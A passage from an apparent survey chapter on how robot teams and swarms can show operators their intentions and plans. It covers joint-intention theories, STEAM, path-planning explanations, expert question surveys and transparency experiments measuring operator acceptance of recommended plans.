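3. Until they mutually believe that *p* has been achieved, has become impossible or no longer matters, they mutually believe that each holds *p* as a "weak goal".

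Mutual belief means that each robot believes something, believes that the other believes it, and so on. A robot has a weak goal if it is still pursuing a goal *p*, or if it has privately found that *p* is achieved or impossible and now has the goal of making this mutually believed. A joint intention is a joint commitment to carry out an action together, with the robots mutually believing throughout that they are doing so.

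Under this definition, a robot that discovers that the goal is out of reach may stop pursuing it but must tell its teammates. Each robot can therefore keep working without constantly checking on the others, because a teammate will tell it if its work has become pointless. Cohen and Levesque present this as a trade in which members accept the overhead of teamwork in exchange for protection against certain failures and misunderstandings.

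The timing is awkward for an operator's display because the joint commitment lapses as soon as one member privately gives up the goal, before any other member knows. Only the duty to report remains. Levesque and colleagues assume that the report can always get through, though they mention that an agreement can include an escape clause, such as an expiry date.

### SharedPlans

The theory of joint intentions specifies when a team may stop but gives little detail on how the team divides its work. Grosz and Kraus (1996) address this in *Collaborative plans for complex group action* with a theory called SharedPlans. In their example, Kate will make the appetizer for a dinner, Dan will make lasagna, and they will make the dessert together. To have a shared plan, they must agree, at least in outline, on a recipe for the whole dinner. Each must intend that the dinner gets made and that the other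 succeeds. Each part must also have its own plan, held by Kate, Dan or both.

The theory distinguishes intending *to* do something from intending *that* something be the case. Kate intends to make the appetizer, so she has to work out how. She can't intend to make Dan's lasagna, but she intends that he be able to make it, which gives her a reason to leave him the pan he needs and to warn him if she is running late. She doesn't have to know his recipe. Similarly, R1 doesn't need to know R2's route to T1 unless the two routes conflict.

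Most shared plans are partial. A cook may have decided to make mushroom puffs without choosing a recipe, or two cooks may not have decided who does a certain job. A display that fills such gaps with a guess misrepresents the team's intention. If nobody has taken task T1 yet, the accurate entry is "T1: unassigned".

Neither theory requires a group mind. Levesque and colleagues reduce joint intentions to the members' beliefs and goals, and Grosz and Kraus use only individual intentions and beliefs, some of them mutual. They also object on practical grounds that robots with group mental states might have to be designed together before they could work together.

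### STEAM

In *Towards Flexible Teamwork* (1997), Tambe put these ideas into software called STEAM, mainly for simulated military helicopters. An earlier version used hand-written coordination rules and failed in ways that resemble the broken convoy. In one run, the commander flew home after a battle and left the rest of the company behind. In another, a scout crashed into a hillside and the company waited indefinitely for its report.

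STEAM separates the activities of the whole team from those of its members. Before a team activity starts, the leader broadcasts a request and waits until every member has confirmed, repeating the request if the replies don't arrive in time. Once the activity has started, a member can end it only by updating what the team mutually believes. For example, a helicopter that sees enemy tanks on the route broadcasts that the flight plan is over and includes the tanks' position, because the others need it to evade them.

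The software also records how the team's success depends on each member's role. Every role in an AND-combination is necessary, while one is enough in an OR-combination. A role can depend on another role, as when a formation follows one lead helicopter. The scouting stage is an AND-combination of the scouts and the helicopters waiting behind them. When the only scout crashes, the others can now work out that the stage has failed. If no suitable member is free to replace the scout, the company returns to base together.

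Reporting everything would swamp the radio, so a STEAM agent sends a message only if

τ × C_mt > C_c,

where τ is the probability that the others don't already know the fact, C_mt is the cost of the confusion if they don't, and C_c is the cost of the message. Teams that ignored this rule and always communicated sent at least 10 to 20 times as many messages. Beyond six or seven helicopters, they overloaded the computer running the simulation. Teams that sent almost nothing got stuck in one scenario. In another they managed with one or two messages, until Tambe changed the scenario so that some helicopters arrived late.

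STEAM's rule for sending messages is designed for teammates, which could be a problem for an operator. STEAM assumes that helicopters flying together see the same things, so in good visibility they don't announce that they have reached a waypoint. Suppose confusion carries a penalty of 5 and sending a message a penalty of 1. If there is a 10% chance that a teammate missed the waypoint, the expected penalty for staying silent is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, so the message isn't worth sending. For an operator in another building, the chance might be 90%, which raises the expected penalty to 4.5 and makes the message worth sending. A team can therefore be well coordinated while its operator's display goes out of date, unless the software treats the operator as a separate recipient.

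### A team intention that no longer holds

STEAM agents have no shared memory; each keeps its own copy of what the team believes. An operator's display is in effect another copy, and any of these copies can be out of date.

Suppose R1 and R2 set off on the better allocation, and R2 drives out of radio range after one minute and breaks down after two.

| Minute | What happens | Display that repeats the plan | Display that includes the age of each report |
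|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | R2 loses contact | R1 to T2, R2 to T1 | R1 to T2, R2 to T1 |
| 2 | R2 breaks down | R1 to T2, R2 to T1 | R1 to T2; R2 to T1, last report 1 minute ago |
| 4 | R1 finishes T2 | T2 done, R2 to T1 | T2 done; R2 to T1, last report 3 minutes ago |
| 5 | R2 is due at T1 | Both done, if the display moves R2 along its planned route | T2 done; R2 due at T1, last report 4 minutes ago |

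From minute 2, the team no longer has the intention shown on the screen. It can still inspect both sites, but not with the planned division of work. Asking R1 would not help the operator, since R1's copy also lists R2 as heading for T1. If R2's computer still works, R2 must report the failure but cannot, which is the case that Levesque and colleagues set aside. Tambe has the leader repeat its messages but also leaves unreliable channels as an open problem.

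The delay does not postpone the end of the mission at first, because R1 should finish T2 anyway. At minute 4, R1 is seven minutes from T1 and could complete the mission at minute 11. Each minute after that in which nobody notices postpones completion by a minute. If the operator notices at minute 10, the team finishes at minute 17.

But R2 may be silent because it is working normally at T1, beyond radio range, in which case R1's seven-minute trip would be wasted. It helps if the robots agree on an expiry date before leaving. If R1 is to take over T1 unless R2 reports by minute 8, the display can show that deadline, and the operator knows what will happen if R2 stays silent.

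Some agent software loses this kind of information even when the radio works. Archibald, Calder and colleagues (2021), in *Observable and Attention-Directing BDI Agents for Human-Autonomy Teaming*, point out that the standard rules of CAN, a language for programming such agents, delete an intention when it can make no more progress, so R2's task would vanish from the screen whether it succeeded or failed. Their extension labels each task as pending, active, successful or failed, and estimates its progress. The estimate can fall, as in their example of an agent that is three-quarters of the way through one method, switches to another after a failure, and is then 40% done. They verified the software with a formal model of a single drone, and did not test it with operators. They also don't provide a label such as "unknown", which a silent robot would need because its last reported status, "active"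 in R2's case, may be out of date.

### How allocation, schedule and routes constrain one another

*CE-MRS* (Schneider, Wu and colleagues, 2024) divides a robot team's plan into three parts, written S = ⟨A, σ, M⟩. A is the allocation of tasks to robots, σ is the schedule, with a start and end time for each task, and M is the set of routes. Changing one part usually changes the others. If an operator asks why R1 isn't going to T1, the system assigns R1 to T1, computes a new schedule and new routes, and compares the result with the original plan.

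In the corridor, the alternative makes R2 drive past T1 on its way to T2. R2 reaches T1 at minute 5 and finds R1, which arrived at minute 3. If the corridor is too narrow for two robots, the alternative, which would otherwise only be slower, fails unless R1 moves out of the way. The question was about allocation, but the alternative fails because of R2's route.

The schedule matters too. Suppose the inspection at T2 can't start until the one at T1 is finished, perhaps because R2 has to switch off the power there. R1 reaches T2 at minute 4 and waits for a minute. On R1's own display, the wait looks like a fault. The experts who took part in Brandao, Mansouri and colleagues' (2022) *Explainability in Multi-Agent Path/Motion Planning* suggested explaining such cases as chains of events, in which one robot's wait affects a second robot and then a third. If R2 is two minutes late, R1's wait grows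 to three minutes, and any robot that needs R1 next is late as well.

As with a single robot, the explanation can only be as accurate as the planner's information, and Schneider and colleagues allow for human error in that information, such as an incorrect robot speed. If someone typed 12 minutes instead of 4 for R2's journey to T2, the planner will send R1 to the wrong site. The operator may spot the mistake if the explanation includes the journey time, but not if it mentions only the shorter makespan.

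### What a display can truthfully show under three architectures

A central planner, such as the one Schneider and colleagues use, produces an explicit plan that can be shown to the operator: R1 goes to T2, R2 goes to T1, and they finish at minute 5. The planner can also compare this plan with any alternative the operator suggests. But the plan is only what the planner has ordered, and a robot may have missed the order or be working from an older version. The display can accurately call the plan the team's intention once the robots have confirmed it, as long as their reports are recent.

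Robots can also divide the work among themselves by comparing scores, as they did in the quarry. Suppose R1 and R2 score sites by distance alone. Each robot claims its nearest site, and if both claim the same one, the closer robot gets it. R1 takes T1, and R2 is left with T2. Each step is easy to explain from the robots' distances, but the team needs 12 minutes instead of 5. If the robots can negotiate a swap, R2 can offer to take T1, which saves R2 seven minutes and adds one for R1. The display can show the current claims, the scores behind them and any swaps. It can't truthfully explain why the overall allocation is best, because the robots may never have compared whole allocations. During a radio gap, two robots may also hold claims to the same site.

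*Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2026) summarizes the behavior of robots that have each learned their own policy, a rule that turns what a robot can observe locally into probabilities for its next action. The robots have no stored division of work and no common clock, so the method builds its summary from what they did. It extracts each robot's sequence of completed tasks, merges tasks that robots completed together, and draws an arrow between two tasks only where some robot's record establishes their order. For R1 and R2, the summary would show that R1 did T2 and R2 did T1, with no arrow between the tasks because neither robot did both.

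They prove that the summary of a run includes every task each robot did and preserves the order in which it did them. Because another run may produce a different summary, they describe future behaviour by simulating many runs and picking a representative summary, such as the most frequent one. Their written answers use "may" where the order is uncertain, for example that task B *may* need to be finished before task C. A display can accurately present a summary as what the robots did, or what they usually do in simulation, but calling it the team's intention would suggest that the robots have committed to it, which they haven't.

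In a swarm, many robots follow local rules and exchange information with their neighbours, which produces group behaviour without a stored group plan. By the standard of joint intentions, such a swarm is closer to traffic than to a convoy, since its members needn't hold any beliefs about a common goal. The display can show the goal that the operator set, the rules, the measured state of the group and a forecast. For instance, it can report that 25 of 40 robots favour site A, up from 18 a minute ago, while the other 15 favour site B. "The swarm is going to A" is a prediction that may be wrong if robots are still switching between sites. The next section covers the questions that swarm specialists ask about consensus.

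An operator can't tell from the word "swarm" which of these situations applies, because some field programmes use it for any large group of robots, including groups that follow a central plan.

### Checking routes one segment at a time

Even when a complete plan exists, an operator may be unable to check it. If 30 robots' routes are drawn on one map, the lines cross in many places. Most crossings are harmless because the robots pass at different times, but a static map doesn't show the timing.

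*Explainable Multi Agent Path Finding* (Almagor and Lahijanian, 2020) splits the plan into time segments. Within each segment, no two robots use the same place, even at different times. Each segment becomes one picture without crossing lines, so the operator can check for collisions by eye.

The software starts at the beginning of the plan and extends the current segment until two routes would share a place, then starts a new segment. For a finished plan, this is quick and gives the fewest possible segments. In the corridor, the better allocation needs one picture, because R1 drives left from its start and R2 stops at T1. The slower allocation needs two, assuming there is room to pass. Its routes stay apart for the first four minutes, but at minute 5 R2 reaches a place that R1 has already used, so the second picture begins.

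*MAPS-X* (2020) notes that splitting a finished plan into segments may produce too many pictures to be useful. Searching instead for a plan that needs few pictures is much harder. With a fixed number of robots, the time to find ordinary collision-free routes grows manageably with the size of the map. Finding routes that need no more than a given number of segments is NP-complete even for two robots, so no known method solves every large case efficiently.

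Kottinger, Almagor and Lahijanian (2022), in *Conflict-Based Search for Explainable Multi-Agent Path Finding*, developed several planners for this. The one that worked best on large maps replans one robot at a time. If another robot uses a square at any point during a segment, the planner treats that square as blocked for the whole segment. It can miss solutions, but it was about as fast as an ordinary planner. On a 33 × 33 grid with 30 robots, it reduced the number of segments from about 24 to about 6, but the robots travelled further.

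The extra travel mainly makes the plan easier for the operator to check. If each picture takes ten seconds, 24 pictures take four minutes and six take one. The easier check may justify the extra travel in a warehouse for hazardous materials, where a person must approve the plan and answer for it. The extra travel is harder to justify where software could check for collisions and the operator only wants to know that it did. Kottinger and colleagues did not test the pictures on operators. They rely partly on research suggesting that people detect crossing lines early in visual processing, which may not apply to a picture with 30 routes.

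The extra travel could also make the plan more tolerant of delays, though the paper doesn't present this as a benefit. Robots that share no places during a segment can't collide in it, no matter how late one runs, as long as every robot waits for the others to finish before starting the next one. This waiting would increase the makespan.

The operator can't tell from the pictures whether the plan is good. R1's route to T2 would appear as a line that crosses nothing, and the operator would still not know why R1 had left the nearer site.

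### Group summaries and the exceptions they hide

An operator can't read the intentions of 100 robots one by one, so the display has to combine them. Grouping them by location ("east wing: 30 robots searching") helps an operator who is directing people around a building, but hides dependencies between wings. Grouping by role ("4 scouts, 26 carriers") shows which abilities the team has left, but not where the robots are. Grouping by task ("T1: R2, T2: R1") shows how the work is divided and is probably the best starting point for a question about R1's move, but it can leave out robots without a task.

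Describing robots as a group hides differences between them. An average battery level of 70% can include a robot at 5%. Exceptions are also common in large groups even when each robot is reliable. If each of 100 robots independently has a 99% chance of doing what the summary describes, the chance that all of them are doing it is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the statement "all robots are searching as planned" would be false about 63% of the time. The summary "97 searching, 2 returning, 1 not reporting" takes little more space and lets the operator ask about the three exceptions.

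Listing every exception would bring back the overload that the summary was meant to prevent. The role structure in STEAM suggests a way to choose which exceptions to list. If any one of five scouts can do the job, the summary can just count the loss of one. If the team has only one scout, or the whole formation depends on one leader, the summary should name that robot when it fails. But somebody has to describe these dependencies in advance, and a learned team or a swarm may have no such description.

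Fixed thresholds are simpler but don't account for dependencies. Schneider and colleagues' explanations leave out schedule differences of up to 10%, which keeps them short. A 9% delay is usually unimportant, but it could matter a great deal if three other robots are waiting outside the same door.

Filters carry a similar risk. Boggess and colleagues let the user restrict a summary to certain robots or tasks, such as the robots nearby. An operator who filtered for R1 would remove R2 and so lose the only explanation for R1's destination. A safer filter would keep any robot whose situation affects the selected robot's assignment. With a central planner, the software could find these robots by changing each robot's travel times in turn and checking whether R1's task changes, as it did when R2 moved into the side passage. The experiments on group displays covered later mostly tested how to draw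 the group rather than which robots to leave out.

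## Surveys of what people ask robots and swarms to explain

A designer deciding what to leave out of a group display needs to know what operators will ask about the group. The formal accounts can't settle this because they start with a question already chosen, usually "why this plan?" or "why not that one?". A few researchers have collected questions from people, though mostly from people who build robots or might one day own one.

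### Swarm experts and two failures after a hurricane

Naiseh, Soorati and Ramchurn (2023), in *Outlining the design space of eXplainable swarm (xSwarm)*, surveyed 26 swarm experts online. They recruited through two British research mailing lists, one on multi-agent systems and one on trustworthy autonomous systems. They excluded six of the 32 people who opened the questionnaire, four because they had worked in swarm robotics for less than a year and two because they did not finish. About 23% of the 26 had industrial roles, and the others were researchers, lecturers or PhD students. Most participants had one to five years of experience.

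The experts read about a hurricane that had trapped people under debris. A swarm of drones had to find the survivors, assess their condition and advise where to send uncrewed ground vehicles. On its way to the search area, the swarm suddenly stopped. Later, it searched the area but missed some casualties. The experts wrote why they thought each failure had happened and what they would ask to debug it. The researchers sorted the answers into six categories.

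| Category | Example of a question or topic | Mentions in explanations | Mentions in debugging questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | What percentage of the robots agree? | 24 | 18 |
| Path planning | Why this route and not another? | 22 | 14 |
| Communication | Are the robots synchronised? | 19 | 6 |
| Hardware | What are the limits of the sensors? | 16 | 5 |
| Scheduling | Why does this group of robots have this task? | 14 | 8 |
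| Architecture and design | How did the designers choose the swarm's size? | 5 | 6 |

The figures are counts of mentions, 100 in explanations and 57 in questions, so one expert could have contributed several. The explanations were also guesses, since the experts had no logs to consult. Experts suggested that the swarm had stopped suddenly because it was charging its batteries as planned, it was avoiding obstacles, or fast robots were waiting for slow ones. The 24 mentions of consensus therefore show what experts find plausible, not how often disagreement among robots makes a swarm fail.

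Still, the variety of guesses suggests that operators can't easily tell why a swarm is behaving as it is. A swarm that is charging needs to be left alone, and one that has lost contact may need help, but both look the same on a map. The experts also suspected communication and hardware problems much more often than they asked about them, so an interface built only around the most common questions would show little about either.

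Naiseh and colleagues exclude multi-robot systems that have explicit goals and whose members carry out both individual and group plans. Their results therefore don't directly cover the two robots in the corridor, or any fleet with a central planner. Some participants blamed the failures on an "initial plan" or asked what would happen if two groups of robots exchanged tasks, so they seem to have pictured such a fleet anyway.

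### Why agreement has no single-robot counterpart

The experts wanted to know how many robots had detected a casualty, which of the casualty's features the robots agreed on, whether one opinion dominated and how opinions would change. These questions don't apply to a single robot, which has one map and one plan. The closest equivalent is its confidence, for example that a shape is 80% likely to be a person. Agreement is a property of the group, and in a swarm without a stored plan, the level of agreement may not be available to any individual robot. It can also change just because robots exchange messages, even if nothing in the world has changed.

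Agreement among robots is easy to misread when some robots copy others' reports. Suppose a robot looking at an empty spot has a 10% chance of reporting a casualty there, and robots make this mistake independently. If three robots each look at the spot, the chance that all three report a casualty is 0.1³, or 0.1%. If one looks and the other two copy its report, the chance is 10%. The display would show "3 robots agree" in both cases. An operator needs to see how many robots made the observation themselves as well as how many now accept it.

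The same caution applies when robots confirm a central planner's plan. Agreement among many robots is not evidence that the plan is right, since the planner may have sent them all the same mistake.

Several experts doubted that swarms could explain themselves without drawbacks. One warned that reading an explanation in an emergency could distract the operator and delay a reaction. Another expected an "extreme cost" with 100 robots. The survey did not measure these effects. A third expert suggested hiding explanations that no longer match the swarm's current state. This would keep operators from relying on outdated explanations, but they might not notice that the swarm had stopped explaining itself.

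### Questions about routes for many robots

Brandao and colleagues studied a setting that the swarm survey left out, in which software plans collision-free routes for a whole group. They interviewed three industry researchers and a professor with close links to industry for about an hour each. Two of the four worked on warehouses, one on mining and construction, and one on computer games. Ten more experts, all researchers or PhD students, then completed a questionnaire. They watched animated plans, explained odd behaviour such as one robot waiting for another, and criticised explanations produced by the study's own software.

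The resulting taxonomy has five kinds of question:

- **Plan:** Why did these robots wait here for so long, or end up in a deadlock?
- **Metric:** Why is this plan optimal, or why isn't it?
- **Consistency:** Why is this area always congested?
- **Algorithm:** Why does the software take so long to find a path?
- **Design:** Why do I need this many robots?

The consistency questions are relevant to supervisors because someone who watches the same fleet every day will notice patterns that an explanation of today's plan can't account for.

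The taxonomy sorts answers separately, by whether the cause lies in the plan, the problem, the algorithm or the execution. The algorithm matters more than the formal accounts suggest. Participants said that most real systems use planners that don't guarantee the best plan, so the answer to "why not that route?" may be that the planner never considered it. Model reconciliation starts from a plan that is optimal in the robot's own model, but these planners may not produce one, so an operator who objects to a route may be right.

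Participants also disliked explanations that covered only one robot. They wanted to know which robots were critical and which others a change would affect. One participant pointed out that a chain of delays typically starts with a single "core robot" or decision, so explaining the last robot in the queue would miss the cause. Even these experts said they sometimes had no good intuition for what a good solution looks like with hundreds of robots.

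The taxonomy doesn't show how often people would ask each question. It may also overstate the importance of "why" questions, because the researchers rewrote other questions to fit that form. For instance, they turned "How should I change the layout in order to reduce congestion?" into a question about why congestion occurs, with a change to the map as a possible answer, though a warehouse engineer might care only about the change.

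Interviewees named on-site engineers as likely users, since they repair robots and close off areas while the fleet is running. But the interviewees were builders guessing what engineers would ask. Answers about algorithms are useful to a builder, who can rewrite a cost function or fix a bug, but may be of little use to an operator who can only approve a plan, change a goal or close an aisle. Brandao and colleagues recommend studies with on-site engineers.

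### How often people ask "why"

Two studies that counted people's questions found very different shares of why-questions. In *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, 15 people watched videos of three planning scenarios and asked 168 questions, of which 157 were why-questions. The most common type, with 75 questions, asked why the plan included an action at all. In *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?*, Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2025) collected 1,893 questions about household robots from 100 people recruited online, and only 9.8% were why-questions.

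The household participants responded to short videos of robots doing chores and to written reports of what a robot had done while its user was out. For each one, they supplied four questions and rate how important it was that a robot could answer them. They asked most often about details of what the robot had done (21.4%), its abilities (12.6%) and how the task had gone (10.7%). Questions about potential problems, such as what the robot would do if it dropped something, made up only 6.1% but received the highest importance rating, 4.01 out of 5. Why-questions were rated second to last at 3.58, though every category scored above 3.5.

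The difference between 93% and 10% probably has more to do with what people already knew than with how much they value reasons. The planning study was about users who know the planner's model well and so have few basic facts left to ask about, whereas the household participants had just met the robot. An example in the planning paper supports this reading. When engineers automated drilling with a planner, users first asked how its model worked and later, once they trusted it, why it had chosen particular actions. Trained supervisors should ask questions like those of the later drilling users, at least until they get new software.

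The two studies also define a contrastive question differently. The planning paper counts 89.9% of its questions as contrastive, including those where the only alternative is leaving the action out. In the household data, 28% of why-questions named an alternative. An interface that relies on operators to name an alternative might therefore often not get one.

Some of the household results should carry over to supervisors. Details of what the robot had done accounted for 36% of questions about the written reports but only 16% of questions about the videos, which already showed them. A person's questions therefore depend partly on what the display leaves out. Wachowiak and colleagues suggest that a supervisor who returns after a robot has finished may be in a similar position to people who read the reports. Participants with more experience of robots asked less about such details and more about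 potential problems, but this group had only 24 people, who had rated their own experience, and only four of the 100 participants had ever programmed a robot.

Other results won't transfer as easily to operators. Only 4.3% of questions concerned future actions, perhaps because participants didn't have to approve a plan and the robots had usually finished their chores. An operator deciding whether to send a robot through a gap would probably ask about the future much more often. Some participants also asked whether the robot enjoyed the task, which supervisors are less likely to ask.

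### Surprise as a trigger for explanations

Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025), in *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, asked when people want an explanation. Their 33 participants, students and staff from several academic institutions, read about a kitchen robot that did something unexpected. In one example, a user tells the robot to load cups into the dishwasher, and it drives away from the cups to open the dishwasher first, because it can't do so with its hands full. Participants rated their surprise from 1 to 5 and answered yes or no when asked if they wanted an explanation.

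Across 120 responses, each extra point of surprise multiplied the odds of wanting an explanation by 3.30 (95% confidence interval 1.93 to 5.62). The probability of wanting one rose by a smaller factor. If the model coded the ratings from 1 to 5, its estimates give a probability of about 42% at the lowest level of surprise, 71% at the next and 89% in the middle. Even people who were not surprised often said they wanted an explanation, perhaps because getting one had no drawback, unlike in the damaged-building study. The confidence interval may be too narrow because the reported analysis doesn't account for several responses coming from the same person.

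Participants then rated six kinds of explanation for usefulness. Explanations that gave only the circumstances behind the action, such as the closed dishwasher, scored highest, at 4.38 out of 5. Those that listed many of the robot's beliefs scored 3.88, and those that named only its overall goal scored 1.59. These ratings are consistent with the case for minimal explanations, but participants did not have to predict the robot's next move or decide whether to stop it. The ratings show which explanations people liked, and people might also like an explanation that makes a bad plan sound sensible.

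Supervisors probably also want explanations when they are surprised, but surprise alone is a poor trigger for giving them. A supervisor of several robots may not be looking at the one that does something odd. More seriously, a bad plan can look normal. If a robot takes the usual corridor because its map is missing a new hole in the floor, the operator isn't surprised and gets no explanation. Wang and colleagues' software keeps a list of the pairs of consecutive actions the user expects. It explains any pair not on the list, then adds it. If the robot later makes the same move, perhaps for a worse reason, the software doesn't explain it.

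After students struggled to follow simultaneous events in their drone interface, Agrawal and Cleland-Huang revised it to give a detailed explanation only when a drone's confidence in its decision falls below a threshold. This reduces the amount of text, but a drone that confidently mistakes a ball for a person, an error the researchers had included in the students' recordings, would not give a detailed explanation.

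### What working operators report

Few interviews exist with people who supervise real robot teams. *A Cognitive Walkthrough of Multiple Drone Delivery Operations*, part of a collaboration between NASA and Uber on food delivery, focuses more on operators' roles and ground stations than on what operators want explained. The closest evidence comes from pilots of single drones.

Grindley, Phillips and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding automation surprise*, interviewed nine drone pilots, five from the Royal Air Force and four from commercial organisations, who averaged 527 hours on medium or large drones. Each recalled one occasion when they had stepped in during automated flight and one when the system had called for it. The pilots talked most about what their displays showed and what the aircraft was doing. They often noticed trouble when these didn't match their expectations, for example when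 an aircraft descended instead of holding its height. Describing such an event, one pilot said they hadn't trusted the aircraft "because I don't know what it's doing".

These pilots wanted displays that showed trends, so they could see a value drifting before it set off a warning. That is closer to "what" and "what next" than to "why". Causes came up relatively more often in events where the system had asked for help, because the pilots had to diagnose the fault before choosing what to do. But they were recalling sensor failures, engine failures and bad weather, and the interviewers did not ask them to compare plans or question a division of work.

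In *Trustworthy UAV relationships*, Parnell, Fischer and colleagues asked six drone operators about swarms, but none had ever operated one. Their answers are informed guesses, though more specific than most of the survey questions. One operator imagined half the drones landing and wanted to know whether only those at the edge of the area had landed, as a precaution. Another wanted to know what all the other drones would do next if one failed.

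The first of these operators also said that in trials with a single drone, the crew would be more likely to bring it down manually if it suddenly turned round and they didn't know why. They would then end the mission even if there was a good reason for the drone to turn back.

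## Experiments that show operators the reasoning behind recommended plans

Researchers have mainly used simulated military missions to test whether explanations improve operators' decisions. A participant commands a few unmanned vehicles from a screen, and software recommends a plan for using them. The researchers deliberately make some recommendations wrong, vary how much of the software's reasoning appears on the screen, and count how many good and bad plans the participant accepts. The vehicles carry out whichever plan the participant chooses.

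### Three levels of transparency

Many of these experiments build on the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model, which Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014) at the US Army Research Laboratory proposed in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*. The model adapts Endsley's three levels of situation awareness to what an operator needs to know about a piece of software. Level 1 covers the software's current state, its goals and the actions it proposes. Level 2 adds its reasoning, including the constraints it considered. Level 3 adds the outcome it predicts, the chance of success and how uncertain the prediction is.

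*The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017) describes the screens that several teams built along these lines. In one, from a 2016 experiment by Stowers and colleagues, the adviser recommended sending an aircraft called Hawk and a ground vehicle called Panther to look for a man. Its messages, sorted by level, were roughly as follows.

| Level | What it adds | In the search plan |
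|---|---|---|
| 1 | Goals and proposed actions | Plan A: Hawk and Panther search for the man |
| 2 | Reasoning and constraints | Hawk is the fastest aircraft. Panther can avoid pedestrians. Both are good at searching in poor visibility |
| 3, prediction | Expected outcome | Hawk should arrive first, and Panther should move quickly on the base road |
| 3, uncertainty | What could make the prediction wrong | The search may take any length of time. The plan assumes a short one |

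As with Endsley's levels, the operator still has to judge whether the plan is sound. The last row may be the most useful for this because it contains an assumption. An operator who has just heard that the man left the area an hour ago can see that the plan relies on a false assumption.

Each level of Endsley's model builds on the one below it, but Chen and colleagues don't claim that the levels of their model do. An operator with only seconds to decide may do well enough seeing the proposed action and the predicted outcome, without the level between them, which shows the reasoning.

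They also expected workload to grow with the amount of information, unless the display saved the operator some calculation. They did not expect transparency to increase trust in general, because an operator who can see that an adviser is unreliable should trust it less.

Researchers have included different information in the transparency levels. The fullest display adds predicted outcomes in one experiment, uncertainty in another and the age of a report in a third. A good result for one version of "high transparency" is therefore weak evidence for the others.

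### Better discrimination or more agreement

Chen and colleagues use terms from signal detection theory to classify the operator's decisions as hits (accepting a good plan), misses (rejecting a good plan), false alarms (accepting a bad plan) or correct rejections (rejecting a bad plan).

Suppose that an adviser proposes 100 plans, of which 80 are good and 20 are bad.

| | Good plans accepted | Bad plans accepted | Correct decisions |
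|---|---|---|---|
| Operator without reasons | 64 | 10 | 74 |
| Operator with reasons | 76 | 12 | 84 |
| Operator who accepts everything | 80 | 20 | 80 |

When the operator sees the reasons behind the recommended plans, accuracy rises from 74% to 84%, but the operator also accepts two more bad plans. Even an operator who accepts every plan makes six more correct decisions than the operator who sees no reasons.

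Signal detection theory separates the ability to tell good plans from bad ones from the tendency to say yes. Let *H* be the share of good plans accepted and *F* the share of bad plans accepted. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½[z(H) + z(F)],

where z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so that z(50%) = 0. An operator who can't tell the plans apart has a d′ of 0. A negative *c* means a leaning towards acceptance.

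Without reasons, the operator accepts 80% of the good plans and 50% of the bad ones, which gives d′ = 0.84 and c = −0.42. With reasons, the shares are 95% and 60%, which gives d′ = 1.39 and c = −0.95. The higher d′ means the operator has become better at telling good plans from bad ones, and the lower c means the operator has also become readier to agree. With a d′ of 1.39, an operator who still accepted only half of the bad plans would have accepted about 73 good plans and the same 10 bad ones as before. The reasons contained enough information for that, but the operator also became readier to agree and so accepted more bad plans.

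When shown the reasons, the operator wrongly rejected 12 fewer good plans but accepted 2 more bad ones. If accepting a bad plan does more than six times as much harm as rejecting a good one, the operator was better off without the reasons. Rejecting a good plan may mean a minute of replanning, while accepting a bad one may mean losing a vehicle, so a ratio above six is plausible.

### Choosing between plans for several vehicles

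Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, gave each participant 24 missions, eight with each of three displays. In each mission, an intelligent agent recommended a first and a second choice of plan. In three of every eight missions, its first choice was wrong once outside information, such as intelligence reports or the commander's wishes, was taken into account. The basic display showed only the plans. The second added the agent's reasons, as text and as a wheel whose wedges stood for factors such as speed and sensor coverage. The third also showed what was uncertain, such as how fog would affect a vehicle's speed.

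When the system's first choice was good, participants accepted it about 76% of the time with the basic display, 87% with reasons and 89% with reasons and uncertainty, according to Bhaskara. Overall performance and trust rose with transparency, but workload and response time did not increase. Chen and colleagues had expected workload to increase.

In *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance* (Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues, 2020), participants defended a base with a mixed team of vehicles, and the three displays followed the same sequence. Participants again performed better with the fuller displays, and their trust matched the adviser's reliability more closely. Their workload did not rise significantly, but they responded more slowly, which the researchers attributed to the extra reading. These results match the earlier experiment's on accuracy and workload but differ on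 response time, which would matter to an operator with a queue of decisions.

*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024) gives the most detailed figures. In the experiment, 131 undergraduates each completed 200 missions, half with a basic display and half with a fuller one. In each mission, they had up to 25 seconds to choose between two vehicles based on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could spot the vehicle, with weights such as 80%, 10% and 10%. Rain or other conditions along a vehicle's path could change these values for that vehicle. The adviser recommended the worse vehicle in a quarter of the missions.

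The basic display showed the importance the adviser assigned to each factor. The fuller one also showed which vehicle it rated better on each factor, the score it had calculated, and a symbol and number for every condition it had taken into account. The fuller display covered all three SAT levels, so the experiment can't show which level helped.

The fuller display made the adviser's mistakes visible. The rain symbol was missing from the graph if the adviser had overlooked the rain, and the number was wrong if it had misjudged the rain's effect. The researchers also put harmless mistakes into 10% of the correct recommendations, so that participants couldn't rely on rejecting every plan in which they noticed an error.

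| | Basic display | Fuller display |
|---|---|---|
| Good recommendations accepted | 85% | 91% |
| Bad recommendations rejected | 72% | 73% |
| Discrimination (d′) | 1.79 | 2.18 |
| Leaning (*c*) | −0.23 | −0.40 |
| Time for a correct decision | 11.9 s | 10.7 s |
| Workload (1 to 10) | 4.6 | 4.3 |

These figures are for the 64 participants who saw no information about the adviser's confidence, and the results for the other 67 were similar. With the fuller display, participants were faster and felt slightly less workload, perhaps because it did arithmetic they would otherwise have done themselves. Of every 100 recommendations, 75 were good, and participants accepted between four and five more of these with the fuller display. They accepted about seven of the 25 bad ones with either display. The result is milder than in the invented example because the number of bad plans accepted didn't rise,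 but showing people the adviser's mistakes hardly helped them catch any.

One reason may be that a missing symbol in the graph is hard to notice. Participants also had the raw figures in both conditions, so they could already verify a recommendation without the fuller display, which mostly gave them reasons to accept the recommendations. Trust ratings also rose, from 2.3 to 2.6 out of 5, although the adviser was just as unreliable.

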